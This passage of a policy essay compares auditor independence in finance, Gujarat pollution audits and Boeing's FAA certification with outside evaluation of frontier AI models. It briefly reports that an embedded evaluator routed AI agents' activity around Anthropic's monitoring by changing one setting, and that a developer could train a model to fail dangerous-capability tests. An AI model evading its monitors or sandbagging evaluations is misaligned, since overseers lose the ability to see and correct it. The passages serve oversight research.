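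Inspections work less well if a firm knows which audits the inspectors will choose. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of planned inspections from people at the PCAOB, at least one of whom wanted a job at KPMG. The KPMG staff then reviewed the paperwork for those audits to improve it. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 for this and for cheating on internal training exams.

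Even with inspections and an independent committee, the company still pays its auditor, and managers still influence the choice. Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright (2010) interviewed experienced auditors for *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era*. The auditors thought audit committees had become much more active and expert, but many said management still had the main influence over hiring and dismissing the auditor. This is understandable, since managers work with the auditors every day and committee members meet them only a few times a year.

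Who chooses the auditor may matter more than whose money pays the bill. *Does Investor Selection of Auditors Enhance Auditor Independence?* (Mayhew and Pike, 2004) tested this with students in a laboratory market. Auditors gave misleading reports less often when investors, rather than managers, could hire and fire them. Choosing an auditor would be harder for real shareholders, because a large company has many thousands of them and few would study the candidates.

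Reformers have suggested other ways to weaken the link between auditors and the companies they audit. Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed that companies buy insurance against losses from false accounts and let the insurer choose the auditor. The insurer would have to pay for mistakes, so it would want a strict auditor. The European Union makes most listed companies change their audit firm after ten years, or twenty if they put the contract out to tender. The PCAOB considered a similar rule but dropped it in 2014 after opposition from companies and Congress. Critics argued that a new firm knows the business less well and may miss more in its first years.

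None of these proposals has been tested on a large scale among American company auditors. The best experiment on the client-pays model comes from environmental regulation in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, requires many factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. The auditor visits several times a year, takes readings from the chimneys and waste water, and sends a report to the state regulator. Under the usual system, the factory chose the auditor and negotiated the fee.

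For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this for some factories. The two-year experiment covered all 473 factories subject to the audit rule in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the rest in the old one. 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, calls it the first randomised trial of an environmental regulation.

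| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The factory paid a negotiated fee | A central pool paid a flat fee, set in advance |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | An independent agency repeated a random sample of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | Added in the second year |

In these repeat visits, known as back-checks, an engineering team went to the same factory soon after the auditor, measured the same pollutants at the same places, and compared the results. The researchers also took independent readings at factories under the old system to tell how honest the auditors there had been.

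Those auditors had been dishonest. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), when the true figure was 59%. Their reported readings clustered just below the limit, where few true readings fell. Sometimes the auditor had not taken a reading at all. Factories often paid less than it would cost to measure pollution properly, and received a passing report in return.

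These figures give a measured false approval rate, which is missing for AI companies. Of every 100 factories, 59 were over the limit, and the auditors reported at most seven of those. They therefore passed at least 52 of the 59, a false approval rate of 88% or more.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. If particulates improved by the same proportion, their false approval rate would have fallen from 88% to roughly 18%. Many auditors worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that these same firms reported more honestly at factories under the new rules, so the improvement came from the rules and not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

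The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with factories under the old system, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator tended to save its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme cases, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment more widely.

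### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. With random assignment, a factory could no longer dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome reading. Because the fee came from a central pool, the factory couldn't withhold it either. Back-checks made it risky for an auditor to invent a number, and the higher fee let an honest auditor afford to take the measurements.

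Any of these reforms might have done little without the others. A randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings. An auditor who faced back-checks but still depended on the factory for future work might have resigned instead of reporting honestly. To separate the effects, the researchers would have needed several more groups of factories, each with a different combination of reforms, but the study had only 473 factories to divide.

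The bonus is slightly easier to examine because it began in the second year. But by then the auditors had a year's experience of back-checks, so a change between the two years could reflect the bonus or that experience. The auditors also knew that the regulator and a team of researchers were watching closely, which may have made them more careful than they would be in a permanent scheme.

The results may also apply better to fraud than to unintended bias. An auditor who writes down a reading without visiting the chimney knows it is false. Back-checks and lost fees deter that auditor well, but would do less for one who sincerely misjudges an ambiguous result. Removing the client's control over pay should help with both, because it gives the auditor one less reason to prefer a particular answer.

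### What AI evaluators could adopt

The payment and appointment rules would be the easiest to apply to outside evaluators of AI models, because they don't require agreement on how to measure danger. Developers could pay into a common fund, as public companies do for the PCAOB, and someone other than the developer could choose the evaluator and set the fee. Evaluators could also report their ties to the developer every year to a body with the power to replace them. That body might be the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic and the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI.

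Random assignment would be more difficult. Gujarat had many auditors who could measure the same pollutants, but few organisations can test a frontier model, and an expert in biological weapons can't simply replace an expert in cyberattacks. If only three evaluators were qualified, each would expect to be assigned to the same developer again soon. An evaluator might also hope to sell that developer other services, so a ban like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley would still be useful.

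AI safety standards are also less settled than emissions standards. A particulate limit is a number, and two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar results. Anthropic and METR studied much of the same evidence about AI research but could not say with confidence whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's threshold. An evaluator with no financial stake would have less reason to favour the company in such a case, but could still get the answer wrong.

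This also makes back-checks harder. To repeat a test fairly, a second team would need the same version of the model, the same tools and enough computing power. Even then, the results might differ because one team was better at drawing out the model's abilities, so a large gap is weaker evidence of cheating than it would be between two chimney readings.

A developer or evaluator could make checking easier by keeping complete records of each test, so that a second team could rescore the same answers without rerunning the model. The second team could then rerun a random sample of the tests. In a hypothetical example, it repeats each test with a probability of 20%, without telling the first team which ones. If the first team had distorted ten results, the second team would have an 89% chance of repeating at least one of them. If it had distorted only one, the chance would be 20%. A safety case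 that rests on a single test therefore needs that test checked every time. Anthropic's February argument about automated research, for example, rested mainly on one staff survey.

Accuracy bonuses would be risky to copy. The Gujarat researchers could compare an auditor's reading with a second measurement of the same smoke, but nobody can measure the true probability that a model will cause a catastrophe. A bonus would probably have to reward agreement with another evaluator, and both evaluators could earn it by giving the answer they expected the other to give. A flat fee would avoid this problem, provided it was large enough to pay for thorough testing.

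Honest reports also have to reach someone who can act on them. Gujarat's factories had a reason to cut their emissions because the regulator could punish them. If an AI evaluator reported only to the executives who wanted to release the model, the executives could release it regardless of the findings.

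## Boeing: company employees who certify safety for the regulator

Boeing's own employees make many of the safety findings that American law requires before an airliner can carry passengers, and they do so on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An audit firm, by contrast, is at least a separate company from its client. The Boeing employees don't need to disclose their conflict of interest, because everyone involved knows that Boeing pays them.

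### How the FAA delegates its work

The FAA has relied on manufacturers' engineers for more than 50 years. The rule *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) created the present system, known as ODA. The FAA authorises a company to act for it, and the company sets up a unit of employees who approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft. According to *Organization Designation Authorization*, a guide by the law firm Adams and Reese, the company pays these employees, but they answer to the FAA while they do its work. The FAA reviews the results and issues the type certificate, which approves a new design.

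Much of the evidence on how this worked at Boeing comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. They examined only Boeing's unit, so their findings may not apply to other manufacturers.

Before ODA, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under ODA, Boeing chose and managed about 1,500 unit members, and its managers filtered their questions to the FAA. This saved the agency time, but FAA staff heard less from the people doing the checking as a result. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, about one for every 62 unit members.

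An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that designees under the old one knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. Boeing paid them then too, but the FAA also had power over their careers. The threat may have been weaker than the engineer remembered, since in one case under the old system the FAA took more than three years to drop a designee whose work had raised concerns at the agency.

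### What the FAA did not hear about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was an update of a 1960s design with larger engines, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to correct this by pushing the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a flight from Jakarta, and the pilots lost control. The same thing happened in Ethiopia the following March.

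In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91. It had at first kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS, but later delegated those to Boeing too.

The House committee found several cases in which unit members knew something important about the plane and the FAA apparently did not:

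| When | What a unit member knew | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Boeing planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training | The unit member agreed to the plan |
| 2015 | A single faulty sensor might trigger MCAS | The unit member asked about it, and colleagues largely dismissed the concern |
| 2015–2018 | A Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic" | Four unit members knew, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
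| 2016 | MCAS could activate repeatedly, which had given a test pilot trouble | The unit member raised it, and Boeing made minor adjustments after finding no breach of the requirements |
| 2017 | A warning that the plane's two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet | Boeing went on delivering the planes |

Boeing disputes the first case. Its lawyer told the committee that the team had simply agreed to keep using the name MCAS. But according to the meeting record, Boeing would also describe MCAS externally as an addition to the older system.

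In 2015 and 2016, unit members spotted a weakness that later contributed to the crashes and asked other Boeing employees about it. Those employees explained the problem away, and no rule required the unit members to take it to the FAA. An international review of the certification, which the committee quotes, found that Boeing's internal procedures hindered unit members from raising such concerns directly with the agency.

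### Engineering error, concealment and delegation

Engineers with no stake in Boeing could have made some of the same mistakes, so delegation isn't to blame for everything that went wrong. It was bad engineering to rely on one sensor and to assume that pilots who mostly didn't know MCAS existed would cope if it malfunctioned. Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will react to such a fault within four seconds, but Boeing's own simulator test should have cast doubt on that.

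Concealment also led the FAA's own employees to make a bad decision, because they lacked the facts. In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, and within hours the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. The ethics board in the Gelsinger case may also have lacked the facts.

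Delegation made both problems harder to catch. The FAA meant ODA to cover well-understood, low-risk designs so that its own staff could concentrate on new ones, but it let Boeing judge the safety documents for MCAS, a new system that could move the plane's controls. According to the international review, FAA engineers would probably have noticed that MCAS could overpower the other flight controls if they had known the details.

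The FAA was also less independent than it appeared. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, once over the MAX's rudder cables and once over lightning protection on the 787. In an FAA survey, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff invited to the wider survey replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond. Still, the result suggests that a company can influence a decision even when the people making it work for someone else.

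### Pressure on unit members

In November 2016, as the MAX neared approval, Boeing surveyed its own unit members. More than 520 replied, and 39% said they had experienced undue pressure. Of those, 80% had experienced it more than once. Some 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Even if none of the non-respondents had felt pressure, about 200 people had, or roughly 14% of the unit.

Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, pointed out to Congress that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure, but that is a poor defence if so many of them feared the consequences of reporting it.

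The respondents blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their two roles. Managers kept a countdown clock for the MAX in a conference room, and Boeing gave the plane's chief project engineer stock options to thank him for keeping to schedule. The same year, he approved the more powerful version of MCAS. He was not a unit member, but he helped set the pace at which unit members had to work.

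Disclosure could not have resolved these conflicts, because the FAA already knew that Boeing paid the unit members. The FAA did not know which of their findings they had made under pressure, and with 24 engineers it could not recheck them all.

### The 2020 reform law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act kept delegation but was meant to reduce the manufacturer's control over the people who do the delegated work.

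The act makes it illegal for a supervisor at a maker of large airliners to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA. According to PolicyRisk's *Interference with the Duties of Organization Designation Authorization Unit Members*, the FAA can fine the supervisor for each violation, and unit members must promptly report interference. Harassment and threats count if a reasonable person would see them as an attempt to influence the unit member improperly. FindLaw's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* includes other duties that conflict with the delegated work in its definition of interference. Including conflicting duties is useful because the rule can then apply even if nobody meant any harm. But a supervisor could punish a unit member with a small pay rise or a dull assignment, and the FAA would struggle to prove the motive.

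Two other changes restore some of the old relationship with the regulator. The FAA must now approve manufacturers' choices of unit members, which makes it harder for a company to fill the unit with pliable staff. The law also protects direct contact between unit members and the FAA, so an engineer can raise a concern without having to persuade a manager first. In 2022 the FAA drafted detailed rules on contact and interference, and the Department of Transportation opened them for comment in its *National Policy Regarding Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference With Unit Members*.

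### What the expert panel found in 2024

The act also required an expert panel to review Boeing. Its findings appeared in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA.

By then Boeing had separated the management of the unit from its design engineers and business divisions, and had appointed an ombudsperson to advise unit members. The panel thought these changes had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but it found several gaps:

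- Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones, so their reporting line had changed only "on paper".
- Company supervisors who controlled an engineer's pay and career also helped to assess the engineer's work for the FAA each year.
- Retaliation was still possible, especially through salaries and the rankings that determine who is furloughed first.
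- Managers who decided on pay and promotion could end up investigating safety complaints from their own staff, and employees doubted that the company's anonymous reporting system was really anonymous.
- FAA managers had sometimes reached agreements with Boeing that overruled unit members and the FAA's own oversight team without consulting them.

The panel did not measure how often retaliation happened, and some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. But even a little retaliation can make an engineer cautious. The panel also calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4% of Boeing executives' annual bonuses for 2022, so they still had much stronger financial reasons to prioritize other goals.

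That September the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

### Returning authority to Boeing

The FAA had already taken some powers back. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing certify that each finished 737 MAX was fit to fly, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production problems. After a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, the agency limited MAX production to 38 planes a month.

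In September 2025 Boeing and the FAA began taking weekly turns inspecting and certifying finished planes. Their findings were similar, so the FAA gave the job back to Boeing in July 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). By then the FAA had raised the production limit to 47 planes a month.

This was a sensible way to restore trust, and it resembles the back-checks on pollution auditors in Gujarat. But it was a weaker test, because the two sides took turns instead of inspecting the same planes, and Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results. It also tested only whether Boeing could tell if a finished plane matched an approved design. The mistakes over MCAS were in judging the design itself, which is harder and more like an AI safety decision.

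The FAA still favours delegation to companies. *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), from NATA, a trade association for aviation businesses, describes new procedures that will gradually replace individual designees with authorised organisations, because the FAA finds organisations more efficient to manage. This moves the system further from the earlier one, in which designees answered personally to the regulator.

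### The case for delegation

There are strong arguments for letting manufacturers' employees do this work. These employees know the aircraft better than any outsider, and an inspector who has never worked on a flight control system may not know what to ask. Guzzetti (2011) criticised the FAA's oversight in *FAA Needs To Strengthen Its Risk Assessment and Oversight Approach*, but acknowledged that the agency can't inspect everything itself. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. To do all of that work itself, the FAA would have to be far larger and recruit many of its engineers from the same companies. Regulators in other countries delegate too.

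The industry's safety record is also very good. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while flying more than 10 million flights a year. That figure excludes both MAX crashes because they involved foreign airlines, even though the FAA had certified the plane. The record also reflects better training, maintenance and air traffic control, not just certification. Still, it shows that a country can delegate most certification work and keep flying extremely safe.

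### How far this applies to AI

AI companies could make the same arguments about expertise and scale, but delegation in aviation has two supports that AI sign-off mostly lacks.

Aviation has a licensing authority, the FAA, which can refuse a certificate, ground a fleet, or take back the work it has delegated. Boeing's largest 737 MAX could not enter service until the FAA approved it in October 2026. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) describes extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights before the approval. An AI company's executive usually signs off on a model under the company's own authority and policy. The company's safety staff have no legal duty to act for the public while they assess the model, and no regulator approves their appointment.

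The other is a set of agreed tests. A unit member checks a plane against published standards that apply to every manufacturer, while AI developers choose many of their own tests and danger thresholds. Delegation works best for familiar technology, and it failed on the MAX when Boeing added something new. The case for trusting a developer's own employees is therefore weakest for the new parts of a frontier model, which include much of what matters.

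Some of the protections could work without a regulator. An AI company could let its model testers take concerns directly to a body that can stop a release, such as OpenAI's safety committee, and have that body approve the testers' appointments. It could also stop product managers from influencing testers' pay or deciding which testers lose their jobs. That would matter in a case like the dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team. The company would then have to check that these arrangements work in practice by asking testers who actually supervises them and what happened the last time they objected.

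## Outside evaluators of AI models and products

Boeing's safety engineers remained Boeing employees, whatever their legal duties. An AI company can create more separation by letting people who work for someone else test its models, as several leading developers already do. But the developer usually chooses the testers, decides what they can see, and has a say in what they publish. An outside evaluator can therefore depend heavily on a developer even without owning shares in it.

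### Who chooses, pays and publishes

Few laws yet require outside tests, so developers mostly arrange them when they see fit. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading developers, says its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate". *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers also decide who gets access to a model and in what form. Researchers who probe models risk losing their access or receiving legal threats.

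According to Brundage and colleagues, writing in January 2026, the developer usually picks the evaluator and negotiates a confidential contract with it that determines what it may publish. The evaluator can typically send the model questions and read its answers, but can't see the model's training data or inner workings. The evaluator rarely gets access more than a few weeks before launch and sometimes has only days to finish. Google DeepMind often mentions outside tests without naming the testers.

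Evaluators get their money from charitable donations and developers' fees. Refusing the fees removes only part of the pressure to please developers, because an evaluator that annoys a developer may not get to test its next model.

A developer that controls publication can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* describes an arrangement with the US government's AI testing institute in which developers can have Scale test a model and then choose whether to share the results with the institute. Suppose a developer hires three evaluators who would each pass 20% of unsafe models and whose mistakes are unrelated. The developer would then have at least one favourable report for 49% of its unsafe models, and it could publish that report while withholding any unfavourable ones.

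Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, recount how a bank that failed to get a top rating for its securities from one agency would go to another. The agencies knew this, so they had a reason to be lenient from the start.

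### Evaluators inside the company

In 2026 a few evaluators began to work inside AI companies, with access closer to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two cases. In March, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Changing one software setting was enough to route an agent's activity around the monitoring. METR also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours. An evaluator who could only send questions to a finished model would probably have missed both problems.

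The second case followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days instead of the planned two to fill gaps in their early drafts. They could not query the model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. However, they published the limits on their access and explained how much the redactions mattered.

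The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to host outside evaluators. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed terms under which a developer could redact material that was commercially sensitive or posed a security risk, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. A finding that a company's best model is unsafe would be both unfavourable and commercially sensitive, so much would depend on who settled disputes over redactions.

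Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedding evaluators makes it normal for developers to set the terms. They point to disputes over what evaluators may publish, and to Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation business. A firm that builds a business with a developer's help has a strong reason to keep that developer happy.

Evaluators who spend a long time inside a company can also become sympathetic to the people they work with. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators and having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings. They still favour a continuous presence, because a developer's internal systems change too quickly for occasional visits to catch every problem. That seems right for finding faults, but it is less clear that someone who has spent a year inside a company would be the best person to tell the public that it should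 stop.

### Where evaluators get their money

Outside evaluators' financial ties to AI developers can vary. METR used Anthropic's models for free during its August review, which was a small benefit compared with an audit fee.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, publishes a list of every donation of $70,000 or more. According to Epoch AI's *Support Us*, one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, has given it about $48 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch depends less on a developer's goodwill than a group funded by fees does. Losing Coefficient Giving would be much harder for it, so any views this funder holds about AI are also a possible source of bias.

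The Decoder reported that AVERI, the institute where Brundage works, had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, and employees of leading AI companies. Brundage said that the employees "know where the bodies are buried" and wanted more accountability. They may also own shares in the companies AVERI wants audited, though stricter audits seem unlikely to make them richer.

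The insurer's interest is easier to trace. Two of its staff co-wrote the auditing proposal with Brundage and colleagues, who recommend that governments require AI developers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks when selling to the state. They also call insurers "natural principals" for auditors, meaning suitable clients. An AI insurer would gain from both ideas, but they may still be good ones, since Joshua Ronen's argument for letting insurers choose company auditors also applies here.

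### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over an AI evaluator's funding concerned FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, which Epoch kept unpublished so that AI developers could not train on them. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had set a record score on them.

OpenAI had paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and their solutions, apart from a holdout set that Epoch was still preparing. The public learned this in stages:

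| When | What Epoch disclosed |
|---|---|
| While mathematicians were writing the problems | Many did not know that an AI company was paying, although Epoch's contract allowed it to tell them that much |
| November 2024, at the launch | Nothing about OpenAI, because the contract required OpenAI's permission; Epoch had asked for it |
| December 2024, shortly before the o3 announcement | OpenAI's support, in an updated paper and a public announcement |
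| After a contractor complained publicly | OpenAI's ownership of the problems and its access to them |

According to the contractor's post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, most contributors had believed that the questions and answers would stay private and that only Epoch would run the test. Some might have refused to help a developer build better models, but nobody gave them the chance. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Epoch accepted it should have been more open.

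Earlier disclosure would have solved the contributors' problem almost completely, because they had a real choice, like the investors in Church and Kuang's experiment who could keep their money. It would have helped readers of the o3 result much less. A reader who knew that OpenAI held most of the answers would have had good reason to doubt the score, but no way to tell whether it was inflated, or by how much. Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and nothing public shows that OpenAI broke it, but outsiders had no way to check.

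The holdout set did more to repair this. It contains 50 problems for which OpenAI receives the questions but not the solutions. If a model does much worse on these than on the rest, something is wrong. But with only 50 problems, a model that could solve 25% of such problems would usually score anywhere from 13% to 37%, so the comparison could expose only a large distortion. OpenAI could also hire mathematicians to solve the holdout questions, although there is no sign that it has.

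Epoch also promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to disclose both publicly. It kept the funding, and by the time of its clarification, OpenAI had commissioned another, harder set of problems.

A wrong mathematics score does little harm, but the same arrangement would be more serious in a test for dangerous abilities, where the developer would want a low score. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to refuse them or answer them wrongly, making the model look safer than it was. Brundage and colleagues report that AI companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on evaluators' test data.

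### What the AEF-1 standard requires

Eight organisations, including METR, AVERI and the research institute RAND, formed the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, an evaluation has to disclose:

- who carried it out and what it covered;
- what limits the developer placed on access;
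- what limits the developer placed on publication;
- any potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

The standard forbids payment that depends on the result. It also lets evaluators choose their own methods, so that a developer can't hire them just to confirm the tests it has already picked. The forum has since set conditions for evaluators who work inside a company. According to Charnock and colleagues, these evaluators should have full editorial control and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer.

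The rule on publication limits may be the most useful to readers, because an evaluator's report of no serious problems means much less if the developer could have blocked it. The rule on financial dependence would presumably have made OpenAI's role public when FrontierMath launched, and the standard would have ruled out a contract that forbade Epoch to name its funder. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* also proposes that evaluators at least signal potential conflicts.

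However, AEF-1 is voluntary and mostly requires disclosure. A developer can still choose its evaluator, pay it, and decide whether to hire it again. The ban on paying for a particular result stops the crudest kind of pressure, but an evaluator that wants to be rehired still has a reason to report findings the developer will like. The evaluators also wrote the standard themselves, and a developer that finds it inconvenient can look for an evaluator that doesn't follow it.

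### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues want to go beyond disclosure and apply many of the existing rules for financial auditors to AI auditors. They would create public registers of auditors' financial ties and restrict the other services that an auditor can sell to a company it audits. People would also have to wait before moving between jobs at an AI company and its auditor.

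These rules are hard to apply because so few people do this work. METR has between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, has 15 to 20. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier models, mostly at nonprofits and government institutes. Many of the experts who could join them hold equity in frontier AI companies, often because they used to work there. Former employees of a private company may also find it hard to sell their shares quickly, although a stock market listing like Anthropic's should eventually make this easier.

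The proposal therefore makes an exception. The lead auditor may not directly own shares in the audited company, but other team members may if they disclose them. A recent employee who would otherwise face a long waiting period could do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor.

This is a reasonable compromise, but the shareholder may be the only person on the team who understands the most important test, and the lead auditor would then sign a conclusion that rests on the shareholder's judgment. Brundage and colleagues recognise that a lead auditor could become a "front" for a subcontractor and suggest a personal signature as one safeguard. A signature makes the lead auditor more careful, but they may still lack the expertise to spot a colleague's mistake.

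Dependence on a few clients is harder to avoid. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees may count as a threat to its independence. An AI auditor whose clients all paid equal fees would need at least seven to stay under 15% and ten to stay within 10%. There may be too few frontier developers for this, so Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit might have to be higher, or that auditors might need other kinds of work.

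They are least certain about the client-pays model. They list several alternatives, including payment by insurers, by businesses that use the models, or from a regulator-run fund, but recommend none because there is little evidence beyond a few cases such as the Gujarat experiment. They still asked for progress by the end of 2026. In November, Kalkar and colleagues found that developers were still choosing and paying their own evaluators.

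A common fund is the most popular alternative, but its proponents disagree about who should run it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pool their money and that the Frontier Model Forum get the fund started. This would make evaluators less dependent on the individual developers they evaluate, but they would still depend on the industry as a whole and could lose funding over a finding that embarrassed every developer.

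Kalkar and colleagues would make the fees compulsory and give control to an administrator in which neither developers nor evaluators have a role. Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a test plan. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked the right skills, but could not pick a replacement. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. Kalkar and colleagues mostly work for organisations that specialise in AI evaluation. Those organisations could benefit from a guaranteed income, but the plan would also take away evaluators' freedom to negotiate with clients.

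The social media company Meta voluntarily put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove content. Meta can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. But the trust needs further payments from Meta to keep going, so the board's long-term future still depends on the company it oversees.

Someone would also have to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects financial auditors. It would set standards, inspect audits, and withdraw the accreditation of firms that did poor work. To make it harder for the industry to capture, many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, and several governments might share the power to appoint them. It would have to recruit its inspectors from the same few hundred specialists, at least at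 first, and some would be judging former colleagues.

### Audit laws in Illinois, Europe and California

In July 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first American law to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The EU's code of practice also calls for outside evaluation, while California has chosen to certify evaluators without requiring anyone to use them.

| | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice | California SB 813 |
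|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an outside assessment | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Developers that sign the code, if they can find qualified evaluators | Nobody |
| What the assessor examines | Whether the developer obeys the law, and its internal controls | The model and the risks it poses | Depends on the job |
| Rule on independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result | Evaluators must be "independent" and "adequately qualified" | The state designates evaluators that demonstrate independence, expertise and documented methods |

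The Illinois law has the clearest financial rule. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says that a developer may pay its auditor but may not make any of the payment depend on the findings. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, describes payment for the audit as the only financial relationship allowed between them, which would seem to rule out consulting contracts. That would match Sarbanes-Oxley's ban on most consulting and go beyond AEF-1's disclosure of financial dependence. But the client-pays problem remains, because the developer still hires the auditor.

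Legislators disputed who could serve as an auditor. The state senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said during the debate that he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from doing the job, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Legislators then added requirements for auditors. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), auditors must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Few such standards exist yet for AI safety.

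The audit covers compliance, so a developer with a weak safety policy could pass by following it. The developer has to publish only a "high-level summary" of the result, within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but no state body has an explicit right to see an unredacted copy (DLA Piper, 2026). The regulator and the public might therefore never read the full report, even if an honest auditor finds serious problems.

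The EU code covers the model itself, so its assessments are more relevant to a release decision. Its weakness is that the meaning of "independent" is unsettled. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still asking experts what independence and qualifications it should require (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). Signing is voluntary, although it gives developers an easier way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. At the start of 2026 neither Meta nor any Chinese developer had signed.

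California's approach works only if customers, insurers or courts reward developers for using a designated evaluator. A separate law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would combine the two approaches by requiring evaluators licensed by the Department of Commerce to assess the largest developers every six months.

### Companies that build on someone else's model

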